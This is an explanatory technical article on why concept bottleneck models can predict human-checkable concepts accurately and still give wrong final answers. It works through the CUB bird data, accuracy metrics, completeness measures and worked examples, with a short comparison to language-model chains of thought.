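# Why accurate intermediate concepts can come with wrong final decisions

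## Concepts, heads and chains of thought

Some machine-learning models produce readable intermediate steps before giving an answer. An image classifier may list features of a bird, such as "curved beak" or "grey leg", and then name the species. A language model may write several lines of reasoning and then state a result. People can check each step, and sometimes most or all of the steps are correct but the answer is wrong. Researchers have studied this mismatch most closely in concept bottleneck models, neural networks in which they can score both the steps and the answer.

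In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to tell Le Conte's sparrow from the Savannah sparrow by six features: a warm-coloured eyebrow, a warm-coloured chest, plain sides, a crested head, a white throat and a striped chest. The model predicted the right species for 81.4% of its test photographs. Some participants saw a photograph, the predicted species and six boxes, blue for each feature the model had detected and grey for each it had not. If the boxes look right to someone who checks them against the photograph, how could the predicted species still be wrong?

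### The encoder and the head

A concept is a named property that a person can check in the input, such as "striped chest". A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has two parts, an encoder and a head. The encoder, g, takes the input x (here, the pixels of a photograph) and outputs one score for each of k concepts. The head, f, takes those k scores and outputs the answer, so the whole prediction is f(g(x)). In the basic design, the k scores are the only information about the photograph that the head receives, which makes them the bottleneck.

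Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) gave the design its name and usual form in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. Two-stage systems for recognising faces and animals existed by 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon beat them on accuracy. Koh and colleagues kept the ordinary network but resized one layer to have k units, one per concept, and added a training penalty for any mismatch between a unit and its concept. In their bird model, the head was a single linear layer. For each species, it multiplied every concept score by a learned weight and added up the products, then predicted the species with the highest total.

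A network can also predict concepts in one branch and the answer in another. Its predicted concepts may be just as accurate, but the answer isn't computed from them, so editing them doesn't change the answer.

A soft concept score is a number such as 0.83, which can be read as the estimated probability that the concept is present. A hard score is that number rounded to yes or no. Scores of 0.83 and 0.97 both round to yes, but a head that takes soft scores can treat them differently. Some models instead pass the head a logit, the unbounded number from which the network computes the probability (a logit of 1.6 gives about 0.83).

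### The CUB photographs

Most of the measurements come from one dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), which holds 11,788 photographs of 200 species. For each photograph, a single crowdworker, not a bird expert, supplied 312 yes-or-no attributes. The answers are noisy because one person may call a belly red and another may call it rufous. Koh and colleagues cleaned them by majority vote within each species, so if more than half the crow photographs were labelled as having black wings, every crow photograph got that label. They then kept only the attributes that at least ten species share, which left 112 concepts.

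The drawback of the vote is that the labels now describe the species rather than the individual photograph, so a leg that is out of sight still has a colour label. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared the cleaned labels with the original ones and found that the two sets agree on only about 82% of photograph–concept pairs.

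### Three ways to train the two parts

Write c for the true concept values of a training photograph and y for its true species. Let Lc be the penalty for wrong concepts, added up over all k of them, and Ly the penalty for a wrong species. The sums below run over the training photographs. Koh and colleagues compared three objectives:

- Independent: choose g to minimise Σ Lc(g(x), c), and separately choose f to minimise Σ Ly(f(c), y).
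- Sequential: choose g in the same way, freeze it, then choose f to minimise Σ Ly(f(g(x)), y).
- Joint: choose f and g together to minimise Σ [Ly(f(g(x)), y) + λ Lc(g(x), c)].

The independent head learns from true concept values, but in use it receives the encoder's predictions instead. The sequential head learns from those predictions, so it can adapt to their typical errors. In joint training, the species penalty also adjusts the encoder, so the concept scores can shift towards whatever helps to name the species.

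The weight λ sets how heavily training penalizes a wrong concept relative to a wrong species. As λ approaches 0, the concept penalty vanishes and the model becomes an ordinary network, whose k middle numbers are named after concepts but need not represent them. As λ grows very large, the encoder learns the concepts as if the species did not matter, and joint training turns into sequential training. For the birds, Koh and colleagues chose λ = 0.01, which gave the highest task accuracy while concept accuracy stayed high. Because the penalty is summed over 112 concepts, their combined weight is 1.12, compared with 1 for the species.

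In the CUB results, task error is the share of test photographs assigned the wrong species, and concept error is the share of individual yes-or-no concept predictions that are wrong.

| Training | Task error | Concept error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.240 | 0.034 |
| Sequential | 0.243 | 0.034 |
| Joint | 0.199 | 0.031 |
| Standard network, no concepts | 0.175 | n/a |

The joint model got about 97% of concept predictions and about 80% of species right. The independent and sequential encoders share one objective, so their concept errors match, and their task errors are too close to separate. The joint model's concept error is only 0.3 percentage points lower than theirs, but its task error is more than four points lower, so concept accuracy alone does not determine task accuracy. The joint encoder's remaining mistakes may have been ones that did not affect the species prediction, or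 its scores may have carried useful information besides the concepts. The table's two error columns are not enough to determine which. The form of the scores also mattered, since task error rose to 0.224 when Koh and colleagues gave the joint head probabilities instead of the logits used in the table.

The bottleneck does not always reduce accuracy. A second task was to grade arthritis in knee x-rays from 0 to 3. The sequential and joint models, which predicted the grade from ten clinical concepts, had a typical error (root mean square) of 0.418, slightly better than the standard network's 0.441.

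These figures date from 2020, and CUB results depend heavily on the image network used. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) lists task accuracies of 69.87% for sequential training and 70.38% for independent training. Saralajew and colleagues, who used a smaller image network than Koh and colleagues, measured 72.6% for a joint model whose concept accuracy was 94.8%. Some newer designs are about as accurate as ordinary networks. In *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026), a concept embedding model, which represents each concept with a vector instead of a single score, reaches 81.8%, compared with 81.7% for a network without concepts.

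### Interventions

In an intervention, a person replaces a predicted concept's score with their own value, and the head recomputes the answer from the changed scores. In an example from Bogani and colleagues, the encoder misses a sparrow's striped chest and the head predicts the wrong species. When the user switches "striped chest" on, the head corrects its prediction.

Users don't have to wait for a mistake before changing a concept. Espinosa Zarlenga (*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, 2026) points out that a radiologist could mark a bone spur as a hint before the model has processed the x-ray. Whether users are correcting a mistake or giving a hint, they are changing a number inside the model, so the result is evidence about the model but only weak evidence about causes in the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might help to predict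 an arthritis grade without causing the arthritis.

### Chains of thought

Language models have another kind of readable step, the chain of thought, which is reasoning the model writes out before its answer. Researchers first got models to do this by prompting. According to *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), a few examples in the form of input, reasoning and output were enough to make a model write its own reasoning, and its performance in mathematics and logic improved. Today's reasoning models learn to do this in training. *Turbo Connection* (2026) describes the most prominent method as reinforcement learning from outcomes, in which the model writes its reasoning and an answer, and the reward depends on the answer.

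This resembles joint training with λ at 0 in the formulas above, because nothing scores the steps themselves. The comparison is loose, since a language model has already learned from human text how people use its words, while a unit in a bird classifier has no meaning until the concept penalty gives it one. Developers can add something like the concept penalty by using process reward models, which score each reasoning step on its own (*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, 2026).

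A language model's chain of thought is also not a bottleneck. The head of a basic CBM receives only the concept scores, but a language model still has access to the whole question, as well as its written reasoning, when it answers, so the answer doesn't have to depend on the reasoning steps. There is no fixed list of concepts with true values to check those steps against, either. For both reasons, the bird models allow cleaner measurements.

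### Entropy and mutual information

Several later definitions measure, in bits, how much the concepts reveal about the answer. They are based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If Y is the species and p(y) is the probability of species y, the entropy is H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y). Four equally likely species give an entropy of 2 bits, which is the number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions needed to identify one.

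Let C be the concept "striped chest", which exactly two of the four species have. Either value of C leaves two candidates, so the remaining entropy, H(Y|C), is 1 bit. Mutual information is the reduction in entropy: I(C;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|C) = 2 − 1 = 1 bit. A second concept adds another bit if it distinguishes the two species within each pair, and adds nothing if the same two species have it.

Prediction errors reduce this information more than one might expect. If the predicted value of "striped chest" is wrong one time in ten, whatever the species, it carries only about 0.53 bits about the species, little more than half of what an error-free prediction would carry.

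Conditional mutual information is the same subtraction, with both entropies conditioned on what is already known. If the photograph X determines the species Y, someone who already knows C still gains I(X;Y|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|X,C) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit from looking at it.

### Four possible causes

In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) sorted the mistakes of a CBM for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of objects and animals, by origin. Apart from photographs with a wrong or ambiguous label, they found mistakes that came from wrong concept scores, missing concepts and wrong weights in the head. Other research adds a fourth origin, which is that the head may use information besides the concepts. Any of these four could explain the mistake on the sparrow whose boxes looked right, and more than one may apply to the same photograph.

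1. A few decisive concepts were wrong despite a high average. One missed striped chest among six boxes is easy to overlook, and it was enough to change the species in the example from Bogani and colleagues.

2. The concepts were right but did not settle the answer. Two species of snake may differ only in a fine pattern that is hard to put into words, so that no concept on the list separates them. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, give a medical case: the concepts that doctors read off a local biopsy, such as tumour grade, cannot show whether the cancer has spread, although the choice of treatment depends on it.

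3. The concepts were right and would have been enough, but the head combined them badly. Oikarinen and colleagues repaired some errors of this kind by hand. To turn a wrong "cricket" into "grasshopper", they changed the weights that the head gave to "a green color".

4. The head relied on something else. Saralajew and colleagues describe heads that receive information about the photograph by a route outside the displayed scores. They also describe scores that carry more than their names suggest, as when the score for "curved beak" follows cues to the species elsewhere in the image.

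## What a concept accuracy score counts

If an encoder misses a striped chest, the model can predict a different sparrow, but the score that researchers usually report for the encoder barely falls. One mistake leaves 83% of the concepts right for that photograph if there are six concepts, and 99% if there are 112, as in CUB. Researchers then average over thousands of photographs, and the average doesn't show how many photographs had mistakes or whether the mistakes affected the answer.

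### Average and all-correct accuracy

Suppose a model predicts k concepts and a species for each of N test photographs. Let c_ij be the yes-or-no label of concept i in photograph j, and ĉ_ij the model's hard prediction of it. Let y_j and ŷ_j be the true and predicted species. 1[…] equals 1 when the statement inside the brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

- Concept accuracy = (1/Nk) Σ_j Σ_i 1[ĉ_ij = c_ij]
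- All-correct rate = (1/N) Σ_j 1[ĉ_ij = c_ij for every i]
- Task accuracy = (1/N) Σ_j 1[ŷ_j = y_j]

A photograph with 111 of 112 concepts right adds almost as much to concept accuracy as a fully correct one, but adds nothing to the all-correct rate. Both measures use predictions rounded to yes or no, so a probability of 0.51 counts the same as 0.99.

*Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Xu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) reports all three figures for several models built on the same image network. Besides CUB, it uses Animals with Attributes 2 (AWA2), which has 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, labelled with 85 attributes, and CelebA, which has about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. The figures below are percentages, averaged over five training runs.

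| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | All-correct rate | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Ordinary CBM | 96.4 | 36.4 | 75.9 |
| CUB | Concept embedding model | 96.5 | 39.6 | 79.6 |
| CUB | Energy-based model | 97.3 | 71.3 | 81.2 |
| AWA2 | Ordinary CBM | 97.9 | 80.3 | 90.7 |
| CelebA | Ordinary CBM | 83.7 | 38.1 | 24.6 |
| CelebA | Concept embedding model | 86.7 | 45.7 | 33.0 |
| CelebA | Energy-based model | 87.6 | 47.8 | 34.3 |

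On CUB, the ordinary CBM got 3.6% of concepts wrong, or about four of the 112 per bird on average. If each prediction had an independent 3.6% chance of being wrong, about 1.6% of birds (0.964^112) would have no mistakes. Giving the concepts different error rates with the same average would only lower that figure. The measured share was 36.4%, and the remaining birds averaged a little over six mistakes each, so the errors cluster in some birds. On AWA2, the same calculation gives 16%, but the measured share was 80.3%.

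Some clustering of errors is unsurprising, because a blurred photograph or a bird facing away makes many features hard to see at once. Confusion between species could also cause it. All photographs of a given CUB species have the same concept labels, so an encoder that mistakes one species for another will tend to mispredict all the concepts that differ between them.

The energy-based model uses these connections. It assigns an energy to each combination of photograph, concepts and species, with a lower energy for a better fit, and searches for the concepts and species that give the lowest energy for a photograph. This tends to correct a stray concept that suits no likely species. The model's concept accuracy on CUB is only 0.9 points higher than the ordinary CBM's, but its all-correct rate is almost twice as high. It still makes about three mistakes per bird on average, but all of them occur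 in fewer than 29% of the birds, which average more than ten mistakes each.

The all-correct rate isn't a good stand-in for task accuracy either. The ordinary CBM predicted the right species for 75.9% of the birds but got every concept right for only 36.4%, so for at least 39.5% it predicted the right species with at least one concept wrong. This can happen because a linear head adds up evidence from 112 scores, and the right species can still have the highest total when a few scores are wrong.

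### Faces with every concept right and the class wrong

On CelebA, by contrast, the ordinary CBM got every concept right for 38.1% of the faces but the class right for only 24.6%. It therefore misclassified at least 13.5% of the faces despite getting all their concepts right, and that minimum assumes every correctly classified face also had all its concepts right. Even the minimum is more than a third of the faces whose concepts were all right.

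The likely reason is how Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues built the task in *Concept Embedding Models* (2022). CelebA lists 40 yes-or-no attributes for each face, such as whether the person is smiling. The researchers took the eight attributes that divide the faces most evenly and made each possible combination a class, for 2^8 = 256 classes. They then supplied only six of the eight as concepts, to study models with an incomplete set of concepts. Six correct values narrow the answer to four classes, and the two missing attributes determine which of those is correct.

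Xu and colleagues state that they followed this set-up, but they describe all eight attributes as concepts. Eight correct values would determine the class, so a wrong class predicted from them would be the head's error. The head would only have to read the class off the concepts, so task accuracy should be at least about as high as the all-correct rate. It is more than 12 points lower for every model in the table, which fits six concepts better. The minimum of 13.5% holds either way, but with six concepts much of it comes from the design of the task and is little evidence of the head's quality.

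### When the answer needs every concept

In some tasks, a single wrong concept can make the final decision wrong. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, trained models to check images of completed Sudoku boards, with some digits typeset and others handwritten. Each of the 27 concepts states that one row, column or block contains the digits 1 to 9 exactly once, and the board is valid only if all 27 hold.

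If an answer needs m concepts and the encoder gets each one wrong independently with probability e, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − e)^m. One error is enough to make a valid board look invalid. An error is less likely to change the answer on an invalid board, because each invalid board breaks at least two rules and the encoder can miss one violation without changing the answer.

The table applies the formula to m = 27 and adds the measured shares for two image resolutions.

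| Concept accuracy | Boards with a wrong concept if errors were independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 2.7% | n/a |
| 99.0% | 23.8% | n/a |
| 97.5% (sharp images) | 49.5% | 25.4% |
| 92.3% (coarse images) | 88.5% | 58.7% |

The encoder would need a concept accuracy of about 99.96% to keep the share below 1%. The measured shares are lower than the formula predicts because the errors cluster here too. They cluster because each digit belongs to one row, one column and one block, so a single misread digit can make up to three concepts wrong.

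The formula works much better when applied to the digits. The model misread 0.3% of the digits in the sharp images and 1.1% in the coarse ones. If errors on a board's 81 digits are independent, the formula predicts at least one misread digit on about 22% of boards with sharp images and 59% with coarse ones, close to the measured 25.4% and 58.7%. The independence assumption is reasonable for the digits but poor for the concepts computed from them. Only half the test boards were valid, and Skirzyński and colleagues found that wrong concepts made a valid board look invalid on 10% of all test boards with sharp images and 28% with coarse ones.

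### Rare concepts and balanced accuracy

Average concept accuracy can also be high because most features are absent from most photographs. A CUB concept that only ten of the 200 species have, the minimum allowed, is absent from about 95% of the photographs, so an encoder that always predicts "no" is right about 95% of the time without detecting the feature. Its errors lower the average over 112 concepts by less than 0.05 percentage points. But they lose a lot of information about the birds that do have the feature, because a correct "yes" would have narrowed 200 candidate species to ten (a gain of about 4.3 bits).

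Balanced accuracy corrects for this. It averages how often the encoder outputs "yes" when the feature is present and how often it outputs "no" when the feature is absent. An encoder that always outputs "no" gets 0% on the first and 100% on the second, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing.

*Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) reports both kinds of score for CUB. The encoders matched the labels on 95.7% of concept predictions, but their mean balanced accuracy was 91.0%. If a fifth of all labels were "yes", for example, the encoders would have missed about 17% of the features that were present and wrongly reported about 1% of those that were absent.

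The choice of measure can reverse a comparison between models. When Saralajew and colleagues trained models on the original labels of each photograph, an ordinary CBM had a concept accuracy of 80.2%, compared with 74.8% for a model that computed each score from a small patch of the image. On AUC, another measure on which guessing scores 50%, the patch-based model did better, with 70.2% against 64.0% for the ordinary model. Balanced accuracy is still limited because it counts all concepts equally, regardless of how much weight the head gives each one.

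### A nearly perfect head and a misnamed bird

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez trained five joint CBMs on CUB from different random starting points. The heads named the right species 99.5% of the time when given the true concept values, but 70.7% of the time when given the encoders' scores, which were wrong on almost five of the 112 concepts per photograph. Most of the species errors therefore came from the concept scores rather than from a bad rule in the head.

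A few concepts that the models failed to learn can't explain the loss, because all 112 had a balanced accuracy of at least 60%. Averaging the five models raised species accuracy to 77.6%, which suggests that many mistakes came from chance differences between training runs.

To measure how far the five encoders disagreed about a concept, the researchers took the entropy of their average prediction and subtracted the average entropy of their separate predictions. The result is zero when all five give the same probability. It averaged 0.033 for a single concept and 0.305 for the species. Small disagreements over many concepts add up in the head. The two measures are not on quite the same scale, since 200 species leave more room for disagreement than a yes-or-no concept, but they rose and fell together closely (a rank correlation of 0.93).

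One test photograph shows a Groove-billed Ani, a black bird. The five encoders gave these probabilities:

| Concept | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black as main colour | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Small size | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| All-purpose bill shape | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.93 |
| Grey legs | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.99 |

They also agreed that the wings and eyes were black and that the main colour was not yellow. Their disagreement on grey legs was 0.47; an even split between a certain "yes" and a certain "no" would give 0.69. The head predicted a Shiny Cowbird, another dark species, and assigned the true species a probability of about 20%, which corresponds to a penalty of 1.62.

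Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez then set the score for grey legs to its average across the five encoders and recomputed the species predictions. Disagreement about the species fell by 0.18, one of the largest effects they found for any single concept. They conclude that the leg colour changed the prediction to the cowbird.

The evidence for that is incomplete. Their test measures how much the predictions disagree, and a drop in disagreement doesn't show that the predicted species would change. Bill shape also divides the encoders in almost the same way. Encoders 3 and 5 predict "yes" for both concepts, while 1 and 4 predict "no" for both, so the two concepts may have acted together. Whichever concept was responsible, concept accuracy would barely drop. An encoder with only those two concepts wrong would score 110 out of 112, or 98.2%, on a bird that the head misclassified.

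### Which labels count as true

All the CUB scores from the energy-based study and the five joint models were measured against labels from Koh and colleagues, who gave every image of a species the same concept labels. An encoder could therefore reach a concept accuracy of 100% by identifying the species and outputting its 112 values, without detecting any individual feature.

Saralajew and colleagues give three reasons why the copied labels match the original per-image labels on only about 82% of pairs. A feature may be hidden or too small to make out. The majority vote erases differences within a species, such as between males and females. And the crowdworkers made mistakes, in one case labelling the body and tail of a bird when only its head was visible. In almost two thirds of the conflicts, the worker marked a feature as present and the copied label marks it as absent, so hidden features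 account for a minority of the conflicts. Uncertainty among the workers explains little, because agreement rose to just 84% when the researchers kept only the answers that workers had marked as definite, about 55% of the total.

The same model's score changes with the labels used to test it. A CBM trained on the copied labels scored 94.6% against those labels and 81.1% against the per-image ones. A second CBM, trained on the per-image labels, scored 80.0% against them and 84.1% against the copied labels, which it had never seen. This suggests that the second model learned what is typical of a species even from noisy labels for single photographs.

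Saralajew and colleagues argue that an encoder that followed the evidence in each photograph would match the copied labels only about 82% of the time, so a score well above that must come from cues to the species. But some of the conflicts are the workers' mistakes, so an encoder that identified features more accurately than the workers did could also score above 82%, although it still couldn't get the colour of a hidden leg from the leg itself.

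Another of their measurements supports the idea that encoders rely on the species. They compared the hard predictions of a concept embedding model with the 200 lists of copied labels. On average, a photograph's predictions differed from the nearest list in about four concepts, while the model's concept accuracy of 94.9% implies almost six differences from the list of the true species. For about 30% of the photographs, the nearest list belonged to the wrong species. An encoder that sometimes predicts the features of a similar bird would produce this pattern and the clusters of errors in the energy-based study.

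On CUB, a "grey leg" prediction can count as correct simply because the species usually has grey legs. Someone who checks the photograph may find that the prediction is wrong. The choice of labels also affects how much the concepts reveal about the species. A classifier given the true species-level values can identify almost every bird, but the best classifier that Saralajew and colleagues trained was right only about 37% of the time when given the true values for each photograph.

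## When true concepts do not determine the answer

The head can lack the information to name the species even when the encoder gets every concept right, for example when two species share every listed feature. The completeness of a concept list is how fully the true concept values determine the answer. Researchers measure completeness in three ways, which can give different results for the same list.

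### The best accuracy that true concepts allow

Let P(c) be the share of inputs with the concept pattern c, and P(y|c) the share of those inputs whose true answer is y. A head that receives only c has to give the same answer for every input with that pattern, so its best choice is the most common one. The highest accuracy that the true concepts allow is therefore

A(C) = Σ_c P(c) · max_y P(y|c).

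The completeness gap is A(X) − A(C), where A(X) is the best accuracy possible from the full input. In an invented set of 100 photographs of two species, A and B, an expert could always tell the species from the photograph. The encoder detects both concepts perfectly.

| Striped chest | Crested head | Species A | Species B | Best prediction | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 30 | 0 | A | 0 |
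| no | yes | 14 | 6 | A | 6 |
| yes | no | 8 | 12 | B | 8 |
| yes | yes | 3 | 27 | B | 3 |

The best possible head is wrong on 17 photographs, so A(C) is 83% and the completeness gap is 17 percentage points. Someone who checked the concepts on those 17 photographs would find them all correct.

### Conditional information

The second measure is I(Y;X|C), the number of bits the photograph adds about the species once the true concepts are known. Espinosa Zarlenga calls a concept list complete when this is close to zero. In the invented example, it is 0.51 of the 0.99 bits needed at the start to determine the species. The concepts supply slightly less than half of the information, although they allow 83% accuracy.

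Accuracy depends only on the most common answer for each pattern, while information also depends on how common the other answers are. Dropping "crested head" from the example makes some predictions less certain without changing any of them. The best head still predicts B exactly when the chest is striped, so A(C) stays at 83%, but the missing information rises from 0.51 to 0.64 bits.

Even when I(Y;X|C) is zero, the answer can be wrong. Suppose doctors disagree about the grade of some x-rays in a way that nothing in the image explains. A concept list could capture everything in the image that bears on the grade, so that I(Y;X|C) is zero, and the best head would still be wrong on some x-rays. But so would the best model with access to the whole image, and the completeness gap would also be zero.

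### Yeh's completeness score

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, designed a score for networks that people have already trained without concepts. They treat a concept as a direction among the network's activations, the numbers that it computes internally. The concept's score for an input measures how strongly the activations point in that direction, with weak matches set to zero. A small second network learns to turn the concept scores back into activations, and the original network's remaining layers turn those into a prediction. The completeness score is

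η = (A_concepts − A_random) / (A_model − A_random),

where A_concepts is the best accuracy that this procedure can reach, A_random is the accuracy of random guessing, and A_model is the accuracy of the original network. A score of 0 means that the concepts are no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means that they support predictions as accurate as the network's own.

The score therefore depends on the accuracy of the network it describes. If the concept scores matched the true values in the invented example, A_concepts would be 83%. For a network with 88% accuracy, η would be (0.83 − 0.5)/(0.88 − 0.5), or 0.87. For a network with 80% accuracy, η would be 1.1, because the concepts would allow better predictions than the network makes. Yeh and colleagues point out that the same formula can measure a concept list against a dataset, without any network. The denominator is then 1 − A_random,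 so η would be 0.66 in this example.

### Explaining the model or predicting the truth

Yeh and colleagues present their score as a measure of how well concepts explain a network's predictions, but their formula counts a prediction as correct when it matches the true label. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2024) replaces the true label with the model's own output. In its example of a model that decides on loans, whether a borrower later repaid has no bearing on whether the borrower's profession influenced the model's decision.

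With that change, Feng and colleagues proved a simple formula for one yes-or-no concept and a model with two possible outputs, coded as +1 and −1. If h is the output, the part of Yeh's score that depends on the concept (A_concepts) equals

1/2 + 1/2 · Σ_c P(c) · |E[h|c]|,

where E[h|c] is the average output among inputs with concept value c. If 90% of those inputs get the output +1, the average is 0.8, and 1/2 + 0.8/2 gives back 90%, the share of the more common output. The formula is thus the same as A(C), with the model's output in place of the true answer. It also needs only counting, with no second network to train.

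Completeness for a model's output can differ widely from completeness for the truth. Suppose a model predicts species B whenever the chest is striped, and A otherwise. "Striped chest" then determines the model's output for all 100 photographs, including the 17 that the model gets wrong, so the concept is complete for the output but not for the true species. Conversely, a list of concepts may determine the true species while the model bases its predictions on the background. Completeness for the output helps to explain why a model gave a wrong answer, while completeness for the truth limits how often correct concepts can lead to a right one. The measurements below concern completeness for the truth.

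### Concepts that are useful only together

A hall light can have a switch at each end, and flipping either switch turns the light on or off. If each switch is up half the time, independently of the other, one switch's position gives no information about whether the light is on, but the two positions together determine it. This relation is called exclusive-or, where the answer is "on" when exactly one of the two conditions holds.

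| Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Light |
|---|---|---|
| down | down | off |
| down | up | on |
| up | down | on |
| up | up | off |

Each concept alone has 0 bits of mutual information with the answer, I(C₁;Y) = I(C₂;Y) = 0, but the two together have 1 bit, I(C₁,C₂;Y) = 1. Yeh and colleagues extend the example to m concepts, each of which reverses the answer. Someone who knows only m − 1 of them can still only guess, so those concepts have a completeness score of 0, and adding the last one raises the score to 1.

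A researcher who ranked concepts one at a time and discarded those that were uninformative on their own would throw away a complete list. Accuracy could also stay flat as someone added concepts, then jump with the last one, so a flat curve doesn't prove that the missing concepts are useless.

Completeness also assumes the best possible head, which may be more complex than the one in use. A single linear layer, like the one Koh and colleagues used for birds, can get at most three of the four switch positions right, even though the two concepts determine the answer.

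### True concepts on CUB

Completeness is harder to measure on real photographs than in a small table. With 112 yes-or-no concepts there are 2^112 possible patterns, and most of those that occur in CUB may occur only once. The formula for A(C) would then give close to 100%, because a pattern that occurs once has only one species. Researchers instead train a classifier on the concept values of some photographs and test it on others.

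Saralajew and colleagues tried to predict species from CUB's original per-image concept labels. They used a linear classifier, a neural network with two layers of 256 units, and a method that combines many decision trees. The neural network did best, naming the right species for 37.5% of the test photographs, about half the accuracy of ordinary CBMs.

A model could improve on that result by detecting the features more accurately than the workers did. Suppose that one feature perfectly separates two species, but workers record it wrongly in 10% of photographs. The best accuracy from the recorded values is then 90%, even though the feature itself is complete. The 37.5% reflects both real incompleteness and recording mistakes. When Saralajew and colleagues kept only the answers that workers had marked as definite, accuracy fell sharply, because the uncertain answers also held information about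 the species.

The labels also reduce each feature to yes or no. A photograph shows how curved a beak is, and that detail may help identify the bird. A soft score could preserve some of that detail, but the head would then be using more than the yes-or-no value of "curved beak".

The classifiers may also be worse than the best possible one. CUB has about 59 photographs per species, and the researchers had to keep some of them for testing, so more examples might have produced a better classifier. Saralajew and colleagues think the concepts are the main limitation, because the more flexible classifiers did only slightly better than the linear one. They treat the result as the centre of a "reference band" rather than as an upper limit, which is reasonable because the shortfall is too large to ignore but its causes are hard to separate on CUB.

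The same difficulty arises with medical data. Skirzyński and colleagues trained a CBM to recognise melanoma from seven visual patterns that clinicians had labelled. Correcting its concept predictions raised accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8%. Some of the remaining errors may come from missing concepts, and others from mistaken labels or the head.

### Robots with unfamiliar feet

To separate these causes, Skirzyński and colleagues made a dataset in which they set the rule themselves. It contains pictures of 7,680 different cartoon robots of two types, called Glorps and Drents. Each robot's type depends on a score, which starts at −16.5 and changes as follows:

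- add 6 for each of five features: a closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae and triangular ears
- add 8 for pointy feet
- subtract 3 for knees
- subtract 2 for elbows

The probability that the robot is a Glorp is 1/(1 + e^(−4.2 × score)). A robot with a score of 0.5 is a Glorp 89% of the time, and one with a score of 1.5 or more is almost always a Glorp. Negative scores make Drents more likely in the same way. A model with access to every feature could reach 99% accuracy.

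Feet come in ten shapes, five flat and five pointy. The training pictures include only six of these shapes, three flat and three pointy, while the test pictures include all ten equally often. Skirzyński and colleagues compared two lists of concepts. The known list has seven concepts taken from the rule, including whether the feet are flat or pointy. The discovered list has twelve, because it replaces the foot concept with six, one for each shape in the training pictures. An annotator who had seen only those pictures might well write such a list.

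The researchers then replaced all of a robot's predicted concepts with their true values, but only if doing so had a reasonable chance of changing the prediction.

| Accuracy | Known list (7 concepts) | Discovered list (12 concepts) |
|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 84.5% | 77.6% |
| After correction | 92.0% | 85.7% |
| After correction, foot shapes seen in training | 93% | 92% |
| After correction, new foot shapes | 91% | 77% |

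An ordinary network without concepts reached 88%. After correction, the CBM beat it by about four points with the known list but still trailed it by about two with the discovered list.

The 77% group consists of the robots whose foot shape never appeared in training, which make up 40% of the test set. For these robots, all six foot concepts are correctly "no" whether the new shape is pointy or flat, so the concepts no longer show whether the feet are pointy. For example, a robot with two of the five features that add 6, no knees and no elbows scores −4.5 with flat feet (a Drent) and 3.5 with pointy feet (a Glorp). If the foot shape is new, both versions of the robot have the same twelve concept values.

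The new shapes are not much harder in themselves, since the model with the known list got 91% of the same robots right. The published rule gives an A(C) of 77.4% for this group, assuming that the other body parts are independent and each version is equally common. The head therefore did about as well as any head could with those concepts.

The same calculation gives about 93% for the robots with familiar feet, and also for all robots when the known list is used. This figure is below 99% because elbows affect the type but are on neither list. Even concepts taken directly from the rule were incomplete, and the corrected models came close to the limit this omission sets.

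For the training robots, the two lists are equally complete, because the six foot concepts always show whether a familiar foot is flat or pointy. Measuring completeness on those robots would not have revealed the problem. Completeness depends on the inputs as well as the list, through P(c) and P(y|c), so it can fall when the inputs differ from the training data.

### Whether more concepts close the gap

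In principle, developers can close the gap by adding concepts. An extra concept can never lower A(C), because the best head can ignore it. But Espinosa Zarlenga argues that in practice concept lists are usually incomplete. Labelling many concepts for every input is expensive, and it is hard to foresee which ones a future task will need. For instance, a list for classifying animals may omit "scales" until someone needs to recognise reptiles.

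In the robot example, which concepts are used matters more than how many. Predictions from the seven known concepts were more accurate than those from the twelve discovered ones. Adding a concept for each of the 71 colour schemes in the pictures would not help, since colour carries no information about a robot's type. Adding the four missing foot shapes would fix the problem on this test set, but it would return with an eleventh shape. The single concept "pointy feet" covers all of these shapes.

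Studies of larger lists find that accuracy rises with size, up to a point. In *Concepts from Representations* (2026), average accuracy on CUB and two collections of everyday images improved with more concepts and nearly levelled off at 300. *Concepts in Motion* (2025) used the language model GPT-5 to generate five separate concept lists for a video CBM, and accuracy varied only moderately between them. The paper also warns that a very large list may add noise and redundancy, which can hurt a trained head even though the best possible head would ignore them.

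These results are weak evidence of completeness, because the heads received continuous scores instead of true yes-or-no values. Such scores can support accurate predictions even when they don't represent meaningful concepts. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced concepts with random combinations of a network's activations and still got competitive accuracy.

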